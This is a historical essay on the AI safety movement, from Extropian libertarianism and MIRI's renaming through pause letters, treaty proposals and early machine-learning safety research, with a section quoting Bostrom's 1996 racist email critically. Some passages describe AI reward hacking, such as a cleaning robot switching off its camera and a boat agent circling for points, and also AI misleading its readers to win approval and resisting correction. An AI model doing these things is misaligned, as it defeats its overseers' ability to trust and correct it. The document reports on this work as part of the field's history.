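Companies that agree to wait for one another usually need someone to enforce the agreement, and the obvious choice is a government. But the Extropians, most of whom still called themselves libertarians or anarchists in 2002, wanted governments to do as little as possible. For about twenty years, hardly anyone in the AI safety field asked governments to slow AI down. Some of the field's founders now campaign for a worldwide ban enforced by inspectors and, as a last resort, air strikes.

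### Spontaneous order and drug regulation

In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) explained why he distrusted planners. He called an order spontaneous if nobody had designed it, and his examples included languages, living things and free markets. He argued that no planner could collect the knowledge a market uses, because producers can't put much of what they know into words and official statistics are out of date by the time they appear. Prices pass on the relevant information without anyone having to explain it. He accepted force only to stop people from violating others' rights to life, liberty and property, and he left open whether even that required a state.

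By August 1996 More was planning to drop spontaneous order from the Principles, partly because the name might suggest that Extropians liked every order that arises without a plan. (A race between AI companies is one such order.)

Drug regulation was a more personal grievance for Sasha Chislenko, a computer scientist who had left the Soviet Union. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), he was outraged that any government claimed the right to regulate the chemicals he took to improve his mind. Max More argued in 1996 that compulsion weakens the link between people's choices and the consequences, and so destroys personal responsibility.

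Extropians also complained, on practical grounds, that a drug against ageing might need a trial as long as a human life before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted that it worked. In a 2002 thread on the list, a subscriber, Ramez Naam, suggested that a company could avoid this by testing the drug as a heart medicine and showing, for example, that 70-year-olds who took it for a year were half as likely to die of a heart attack.

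When the Extropians did enter politics, they fought restrictions. Hughes describes how Natasha Vita-More, an artist and More's wife, announced a lobby in 2001 to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Its opponents included Greenpeace and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who wanted the world to give up the most dangerous technologies.

### The proactionary principle

*The Proactionary Principle*, which More wrote after a 2004 Extropy Institute conference, turned these attitudes into a policy rule. He was attacking the precautionary principle, which environmentalists had written into many treaties. Under a well-known version from 1999, if an activity threatens harm, people should take precautions even before science has established the cause, and whoever proposes the activity must prove it safe. More's principle instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict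 a technology.

Max More thought the precautionary principle made people imagine the worst about an invention while assuming that doing without it was harmless. He argued that restrictions can also kill, because they make countries poorer and poorer countries have sicker citizens. If earlier generations had followed the principle, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. He preferred the common law, under which people pay for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

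His principle does allow restrictions if a harm is severe and reasonably likely and the measures are proportionate to it. In a revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he added that decision makers should set a trigger for reconsidering each decision.

The principle doesn't clearly settle whether to ban superintelligence. Max More ranked proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which counts against a ban. But he also put human lives first and treated irreversible harms as worse than temporary ones, so somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent could use his criteria to defend a ban.

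### Hibbard's answer in 2003

Yudkowsky was not calling for such a ban in 2001. Joy had written that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He asked to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons first, as a test. He expected computers to keep getting cheaper until a lone hacker in a basement could build an AI.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the guidelines neglected politics, which he called a fundamental error. In reply, Yudkowsky challenged him to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. Yudkowsky said no advocate of regulation had yet been able to do so.

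Three days later, Hibbard named one. His law would cover any machine that learns and can perform more than about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. He pointed out that there are few chip factories, so a government could reserve the most powerful chips for computing centres that it inspects. Inspectors would sit in the design teams, and a treaty would create an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

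He also wanted the law to give every such machine one initial goal, human happiness, which it would learn to recognise from faces and voices. This was the weak part of his proposal, and Yudkowsky later objected that a machine with this goal might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. But the rules on chips and inspections did meet the challenge, and they closely resemble what Yudkowsky proposed twenty years later.

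### Grace on the missing option

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting group AI Impacts, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She joked that her colleagues were arrogant enough to think they might build a god, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She was describing her own part of the field and said that others might have had different conversations.

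Grace's colleagues had argued, among other things, that China or a careless company would develop the technology first, that regulators would not understand it, and that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as enemies and Luddites. She also suspected some motives that people mentioned less often. Those who hoped AI would let them live for centuries didn't want to die just before it arrived, and people who loved technology found it painful to oppose any of it. Subscribers to the Extropians list would have recognized both motives.

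She answered the point about regulators with evidence that libertarians normally use against regulation. The FDA, she wrote, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. She also listed nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food as valuable technologies that caution had held back. She argued that clumsy rules slow things down all the time, so a regulator who only wants to slow AI down doesn't need to understand it very well.

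Grace also doubted that AI developers were in an arms race at all. In her simple game, two players each decide whether to build AI. A player who builds gives up one unit. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If no disaster happens, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. Grace worked out the case of a 50 per cent risk, and the other rows follow from the same rules.

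| Risk of disaster if anyone builds | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Build 7, hold back 0 | Build −2, hold back −10 | Always build |
| 50% | Build −1, hold back 0 | Build −6, hold back −10 | Copy the rival |
| 95% | Build −10, hold back 0 | Build −10.5, hold back −10 | Never build |

Grace's game is an ordinary arms race if the risk of disaster is below 45 per cent. Above 90 per cent, no rational player would build. In between, each player will hold back if the other does, so a treaty needs inspectors more than punishments. Grace made up the payoffs, and the result depends heavily on them. If a disaster meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, mutual restraint would be stable from a risk of about 8 per cent.

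### From six months to a treaty

Three months after Grace's essay, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, together with Elon Musk and many others, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The letter specified no verification method or penalties. The organisers stressed in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

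No major laboratory paused. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote on Twitter that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for them to pause technologies they did not understand (Fortune, 2023). His argument resembles More's views in 1991, though Ng could have reached it without the Extropians. The linguist Emily Bender objected from the opposite side, saying that the letter fed the hype about AI.

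Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would lower the limit as training methods improved and would track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, so a six-month pause would not help much.

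On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader defended Yudkowsky's article as a call for enforceable treaties. Another replied that it went much further, because Yudkowsky would support attacking countries that had never signed.

When MIRI turned to policy in 2024, it adopted Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted to ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

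MIRI's governance researchers then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed. Owners of more than sixteen H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2022), or the equivalent, would have to register them and accept monitoring. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about two years to reach the limit. One H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which was Hibbard's threshold in 2003.

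The Future of Life Institute tried for a broader coalition in October 2025 with a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, a poll released at the same time found that about two in three American adults agreed that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the signatories had not explained how such a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that agreeing on a goal gives people a reason to work out the details. MIRI's draft treaty supplied many of those details a few weeks later.

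### Bills, calls and limits in 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's Berkeley offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The Act's central prohibition matches MIRI's aim, but creating a federal department conflicts sharply with the Extropians' distrust of the state.

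People in the field disagree about working with populists. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a mass movement might end up with rules on data centres and child safety while dropping the issue of extinction, which ranks last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answered that Congress will act anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

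Governments and companies have agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and The Next Web (November 2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the text is too weak.

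Three weeks later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Of all the proposals since 2023, OpenAI's is the closest to More's ideal of voluntary coordination, and it has the usual weakness that a rival can stay out. Inspectors would also need a company's cooperation to measure what an unreleased model can do, whereas they can count chips from outside.

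Some employees of AI companies have asked for preparations that would make a later slowdown possible. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised them for writing about "pacing" development and avoiding words like "pause" and "shutdown". He thought they could hardly have said more without losing signatures.

### Why people with libertarian habits accepted force

More's case for letting people take risks assumes that they mostly risk their own lives, and that others survive to learn from the result. That is true of a person who tries an untested drug, but a company that loses control of a superintelligence kills people who never agreed to the experiment, and nobody is left to sue it. Liability would fail even in disasters far short of extinction. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley used, ten million deaths would cost $70 trillion, more than any company could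 pay.

On these assumptions, More's own 1991 rule permits coercion, since he allowed force to protect other people's lives. Grace wrote that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so making them slow down does not wrong them. A libertarian can accept this without changing any principle if the danger is real. One LessWrong commenter wrote that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were 1 per cent and support them if it were above 50 per cent.

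Changed circumstances probably influenced Yudkowsky more than any change in his politics. The lone hacker he had imagined never appeared, because the most advanced AI turned out to need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories make. This made a ban much easier to enforce than he had expected in 2001. MIRI had also given up on its main technical project.

### Narrow rules and old dislikes

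Some of the old distrust of the state survives in the choice of what to regulate. More argued that planners fail because they need to know too much, but an inspector who counts chips needs to know very little and can leave the rest of the economy alone. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI. However, people with no libertarian background also like narrow rules, because such rules are easier to pass.

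The rules may not stay narrow. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's limit would match GPT-4 within about three years. For this reason, MIRI also wants to restrict research, which is far more intrusive than counting chips because the government would decide which mathematical ideas people may publish.

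Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz have also kept their dislike of regulators in other areas, and treat AI as an exception. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky blamed the American medical system, including the FDA, for keeping a safer intravenous feed from babies who were dying without it. Alexander has often criticised the FDA's delays. Mowshowitz founded an organisation that campaigns against the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports.

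### Those who never changed sides

More, who debated AI with Yudkowsky again in January 2026, had set out his main objections to global controls twenty years earlier. Speaking about nanotechnology, More (2006) said that no terrorist would submit a weapon to a regulator, so rules would mainly bind the least dangerous people. This objection is weaker against limits on AI as long as dangerous AI needs a building full of chips that satellites and customs officers can find, but it will become stronger as training gets cheaper.

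He also warned that a global regulator could impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone. When countries have different rules, people can see which do better, but a worldwide ban makes that comparison impossible. Supporters of such a ban have to accept this loss, because a single exception could defeat the purpose.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) dismissed the pause letter by recalling earlier prophecies of doom, including a forecast that three-quarters of animal species would be extinct before 2000. In November 2026 it ran a headline that the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI. The failed prophecies are a fair warning against confidence, but they are poor evidence about human extinction, since nobody would be left to look back on a correct forecast of it.

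Bans can also outlast the reasons for them. The signatories of the 2025 statement set conditions for lifting their ban but no date for reviewing it, though More's principle would have required one. For about thirty years after 1978, American utilities ordered no reactors that they went on to build. Grace lists nuclear power among the technologies that caution held back, yet she found it hard to take seriously the fear that AI research, once halted, would never start again.

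## The Singularity Institute changes its name

MIRI dropped the word "singularity" from its name about ten years before it began asking governments to ban superintelligence. The institute had taken the word from Vinge and the Extropians, and its staff came to see the word as a handicap. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, explained why in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, which he posted on LessWrong by early September 2012.

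A potential supporter had sent the institute's short summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", read no further, and sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil had used the word for the accelerating improvement of many technologies. The institute's summary didn't mention accelerating change. By "Singularity", its staff meant Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on the trends Kurzweil described, and most of them had no firm view on how long computers would keep getting faster. A British friend of Muehlhauser's never used the word when discussing AI risk, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's singularity "a bit mental". Yudkowsky had complained about the looser meaning in 2001, and the institute was now close to giving up the argument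 over it.

Muehlhauser first suggested four names: the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. (Separate organisations are now called the Center for AI Safety and AI Impacts.) One reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another asked whether that academic would have thought better of it after reading further, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. A third said the old name attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas. Several readers also opposed using "Friendly" in the new name, and one of them feared outsiders would imagine androids built to be people's friends.

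### The sale of the Summit

Muehlhauser had thought a name change within the next year very unlikely, but the sale of the Summit forced one. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, taught students and executives about fast-moving technologies from a campus at a NASA research park. On 6 December 2012 it announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org (Singularity University, 2012). It planned to extend the conference to its own subjects, including energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. Muehlhauser said in the same announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and the buyer's plans fit that broader meaning.

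The sale was part of a larger reorganisation. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He said it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. The new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over its interest in teaching people to reason better. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", a term the institute still used.

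The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and had done market research before choosing a new one. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and had warned that its work could change over time. MIRI said university departments have dull names for the same reasons, and called the vagueness of its new name "a feature, not a bug".

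In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, one participant reported that almost everyone they met who didn't know the two organisations well confused them, including nearly every journalist. Most of the others liked the new name, though one called it adequate and "not especially inspiring". Another asked for a replacement for "singularitarian" too. One wrote that the old name had sounded futuristic and the new one sounded technical, but that these were "still the same people, doing the same things".

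MIRI's official explanation was therefore true but incomplete. The name changed that winter because the institute had sold it, but Muehlhauser had explained in an earlier post why the institute was willing to sell. His reasons had more to do with AI researchers' contempt for the word "singularity" than with a rival's brand.

### From Friendly AI to alignment

The term "Friendly AI" outlasted the institute's old name by nearly two years. According to a participant in *When was the term "AI alignment" coined* who had access to MIRI's drafts, the institute's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same participant recalled that Stuart Russell had suggested "alignment" to MIRI that year, but when someone else asked Russell at a public event, he said he hadn't coined the term. Russell was among the first to use it in print.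 He had come to the problem as a computer science professor and was not part of the Extropians' circle.

The term "AI alignment" spread slowly. *Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"* traces it from an essay Russell published in November 2014 to Yudkowsky in 2015 and Christiano in 2016. Christiano kept calling part of the problem "AI control" for a while, but had renamed his blog *AI Alignment* by 2018. A newsletter and the Alignment Forum also adopted the term that year, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought it to general readers in 2020.

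The meaning changed too. In 2001 Yudkowsky had defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits people. MIRI used a similar definition in its December 2014 agenda, calling a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In a second agenda, about machine learning, MIRI was by July 2016 using "aligned" as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators. An AI aligned in that sense could help its operators rob a bank, which a Friendly AI would not do. Researchers still use the word in both senses.

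"Singularity" itself gave way more gradually to "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". Both terms already existed, and writers mostly replaced one of the circle's words with others that sounded more technical. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, says that people adopted "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" to get away from the fringe rhetoric of the early singularitarians. Muehlhauser's post supports her account of the motive. He also gives a reason unrelated to image, that most people by then took "singularity" to mean a different theory.

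The World Transhumanist Association, meanwhile, became Humanity+. The plus sign comes from "H+", the movement's abbreviation for transhumanism, so anyone who knew the movement would have recognised it.

### Bostrom's e-mail

The Extropians' old messages were still archived after the institute changed its name. On 9 January 2023, Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that he had heard somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and that he wanted to publish the worst of his own contributions first. He had sent the email in 1996, while he was a student in London.

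*Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes the message at length. It came from a thread about offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He explained that he meant a lower average IQ, which he thought probable from his reading, and that he did not dislike Black people or want them treated badly. He added that most people would hear only hatred in the sentence, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He concluded that he and other subscribers might appreciate such bluntness, but that it would work less well on people "out there" and could do him some personal damage.

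In 2023 he called the e-mail disgusting, said it had not represented his views even when he wrote it, and recalled apologising within 24 hours. He said it was deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to people who knew more about it. He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood" but favoured giving parents a wide choice in genetic screening, including for some enhancements.

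Oxford told Cherwell that it was investigating and that it condemned the views in the e-mail "in the strongest terms possible". The philosophy faculty rejected both the views and the language. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student of classics and philosophy, said the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. The university finished its investigation in August. In the extract from its findings that Bostrom later added to his apology, it told him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted the apology as sincere. (Oxford closed his institute the following April, but the faculty's freeze on its hiring went back to 2020.)

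The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruist movement, responded faster and got into more trouble. In a one-paragraph statement on 12 January, it condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, objected the next morning. He argued that effective altruists value people about equally because people seem to differ little in the ways that matter morally, and that they could in principle revise this finding. He also complained that the statement was unclear about whether it condemned the e-mail or the apology, parts of which he thought reasonable. Amber Dawn, another member, answered that "count equally" only means that one person's wellbeing matters no more than another's. A health service can give priority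 to a young patient, who has more years to lose, without valuing an old one less. In an archived copy of the thread, Habryka's comment has 177 points and Dawn's has 187.

Dawn's reading is the more natural one, and the Centre later said that was what it meant. In *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, Hashim (2023) apologised for the statement's wording eight days after posting it. He had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and thought publishing it on the movement's own forum had been a mistake, though he was glad the Centre had said something.

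Members disagreed just as sharply about the apology. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* called the apology cowardly because Bostrom had dwelt on the message's age and his fear of being smeared. A Black Nigerian commenter replied that the affair had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, who had not pretended to hold more acceptable views than he did. Someone else thought this kind of honesty overrated, arguing that an atheist who wanted to help women in rural Afghanistan would achieve more by claiming to be a Muslim.

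A participant in *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* could not tell whether Bostrom thought the e-mail was wrong or merely bad publicity. A commenter under *Do better, please* found the forum's reaction worse than the e-mail. The reaction had shaken this member's faith in the movement more than the fall of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

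Bostrom may have refused to give an opinion on genetics because he really didn't know, or because he still held an old belief that he had learned not to voice. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because he recommended exactly that kind of caution in the e-mail. Oxford's investigators spent months on the case and reached the more charitable conclusion, but the public has seen only the extract.

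### Disguise or change of mind

The reason for the changes in vocabulary is also unclear. People may have kept their aims and found more respectable words for them, changed their minds, or simply been talking to a different audience.

The best document for the first reading is by Hughes, who argued in 2002 that libertarian transhumanists cared only about individual liberty and so had no answer to the public's worries about the equity and safety of new technology. He wanted a democratic transhumanism with a better chance of "attracting a mass following". Gleiberman quotes his closing advice to give up the movement's "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to make the technologies "safe, effective, and equitably distributed". She reads this as a strategy for rebranding transhumanism.

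Hughes thought that talking about safety and fairness would win support, but he published this advice openly and had his own political reasons to believe in it. The advice is also poor evidence about the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI* the year before, so he didn't need Hughes to tell him about safety, and the institute did little with the advice about government for about twenty years.

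*The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, retells a story from his institute about dinners at which Oxford seated promising academics next to rich donors. Bostrom is supposed to have talked earnestly to one of the donors, James Martin, about existential risk and transhumanism. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. The story is lore, and the details are hazy after twenty years. If it is roughly right, Bostrom was not hiding much, even from a potential donor, with whom he had the most reason to be careful. In 2015 The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* described *Superintelligence* as a response to ideas he had met when he became a transhumanist. MIRI was also open about its past, and gave its old name in the first sentence when it launched its new website in February 2013.

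The institute changed its name almost entirely because its audience had changed. It wanted to hire mathematicians, who disliked the word "Singularity", and its staff carried on with the same work. The institute, now called MIRI, said at the time that its mission "remains the same", which was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. But in 2000 its mission had been to create such an intelligence, so if anything the announcement made the institute look more consistent than it had been.

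MIRI now campaigns to stop everyone, including itself, from building the machine it was founded to build. Giving up that goal is better evidence of what its people want than the change of name, and it suggests that they don't secretly still want a singularity as fast as possible. They may still hope for a transhuman future later on, since a long halt is compatible with that hope.

The institute's e-mails and grant applications from 2012 to 2014 could help settle whether it concealed its plans. If they describe plans that its public writing had dropped, they would be strong evidence of concealment. If they contain the same complaints about Kurzweil that Muehlhauser posted on LessWrong, there was little to conceal.

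## Effective altruists and machine learning researchers enter the field

GiveWell (2010) published Holden Karnofsky's view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and deserved serious discussion, though he did not think the institute was a good place to send money. By May 2012, he thought its work might be making things worse. That month, he gave LessWrong's readers a long list of its problems, four months before Muehlhauser asked them to suggest a new name for the institute.

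### Karnofsky's objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts have proved a system secure and later found that the proof was wrong or that they had proved the wrong thing. Karnofsky wrote that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

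Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. A tool works out a plan and shows it to the user, who decides whether to follow it, while an agent carries out its plan itself. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it displays the best route and leaves the choice to the driver. Karnofsky argued that in nearly all software, a programmer can leave out the instruction to act. A very intelligent tool could then help people test a goal before they gave it to an agent.

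He also doubted that a theory of Friendliness would ever be used. In his view, it would matter only if AI jumped far past human ability in one step and then pursued a single built-in goal. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

He was even less impressed with the institute as an organisation. Its staff thought themselves unusually rational but had few achievements. Its supporters cited Thiel and Kurzweil as endorsers, but both had seemed to disagree with the institute when he heard them speak at the Summits. The 2009 theft had cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money until a better organisation appeared.

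Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, accepted most of the complaints about past competence and said that the institute had not answered the others clearly in writing. Yudkowsky challenged the distinction between tools and agents in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can check this by reading the sequence, so people have to trust the tool or ask it for an explanation. But a program that chooses its explanations by their effect on the reader has an incentive to mislead if, say, it scores well whenever the reader approves. He concluded that building a safe tool would require the same specialists as building a safe agent. He also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a trading program buys shares faster than anyone could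 approve the order.

Yudkowsky has so far been closer to right about whether AI would remain a tool. The first popular chatbots only answered questions, much as Karnofsky had imagined, but companies soon let them act because customers found agents more useful. Karnofsky has the better record on theories written in advance, since the institute gave up on its main line of research in 2020. His idea that a tool could help design a safe agent is also close to the AI companies' current plan.

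### Why he changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy and had made AI risk one of its priorities. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his own change of view "a major factor" in the decision. The institute's arguments had not changed much, but he had revised his guess about why experts ignored them, as he explained in a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

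In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that computer scientists knew of a strong counterargument and hadn't bothered to publish it. He thought it was likely to be his own distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reasons to dismiss the risk. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out, thought it made the institute's case more clearly than the institute had, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools. He decided that nobody could yet claim to be the relevant expert.

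He also lost confidence in the tool argument. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and this can make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons, also makes it very hard to see why a program makes a particular recommendation.

Karnofsky's reasoning justified no longer deferring to the experts, but it gave less support to the institute, because a claim nobody has refuted may be one nobody has examined. He also knew the people involved much better by then. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and now led Open Philanthropy's grants to the effective altruist community. Karnofsky thought his social circle had influenced him relatively little, though people are poor judges of what influences them.

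Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman were among the people who introduced him to the idea, starting in 2007, and they pointed him to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". When he tried such arguments on his friends, they generally found them crazy "in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". Open Philanthropy later became a new source of money for the field, though its argument for giving came from the old circle.

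Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. All three men on the 2011 call, including Tallinn, ended up connected with the company, one as a founder, one as an investor and one as an employee. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible.

### Puerto Rico

Open Philanthropy began a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014, then paused it to wait for a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the conference a landmark and counts more than 8,000 signatures on the open letter that followed. The letter called for safe and beneficial AI and came with a research agenda.

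The letter was vague enough for almost any AI researcher to sign, and Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*. But reports from the conference convinced him that the experts had no hidden counterargument. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy added money to the resulting grants programme.

Machine learning researchers also brought influence over companies that the institute had never had. Belfield points out that companies compete for a small supply of these researchers, so they can't easily ignore their objections. In 2018, after some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI project, the company announced that it would not renew the contract.

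### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016. Its six authors included Dario Amodei, who had found the word "friendly" too vague in 2011, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on the institute's mathematics. They wrote about accidents that bad design might cause in real systems, and hardly needed to mention superintelligence. They illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

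- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but not a lost phone, and its owner has no time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
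- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous in a factory.

The vase example shows why these problems are harder than they look. Suppose the robot loses a point for every second it takes to deliver a box. Going around the vase takes ten seconds and going through it takes eight, so the robot breaks the vase to save two points. A three-point penalty for breaking the vase would prevent this, but the designer would have to think of every other breakable object in the building too. If the designer instead penalizes the robot for changing anything, the robot may score best by standing still or by stopping people from moving the furniture.

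Researchers could run experiments on problems like these. In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game. The program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, where it could hit the same targets over and over, even as the boat caught fire and rammed others. It never finished the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

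### What the new agenda kept

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the 2016 paper as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's fears. The connection is easy to see for some of the paper's five problems. In 2007 Yudkowsky imagined asking a machine to get his mother out of a burning building, which then explodes and throws her clear. The explosion is a side effect in the 2016 paper's sense, like the robot knocking over a vase in that paper's example.

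| The institute's earlier concern | What machine learning researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| A wish granted in a destructive way | Negative side effects |
| A goal that misses the point, such as a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces | Reward hacking |
| An AI that changes faster than its programmers can review | Scalable oversight |
| An AI that resists correction | Not one of the five, but a separate line of work from 2016 |
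| Decision theory | Mostly dropped |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Dropped in favour of human ratings |

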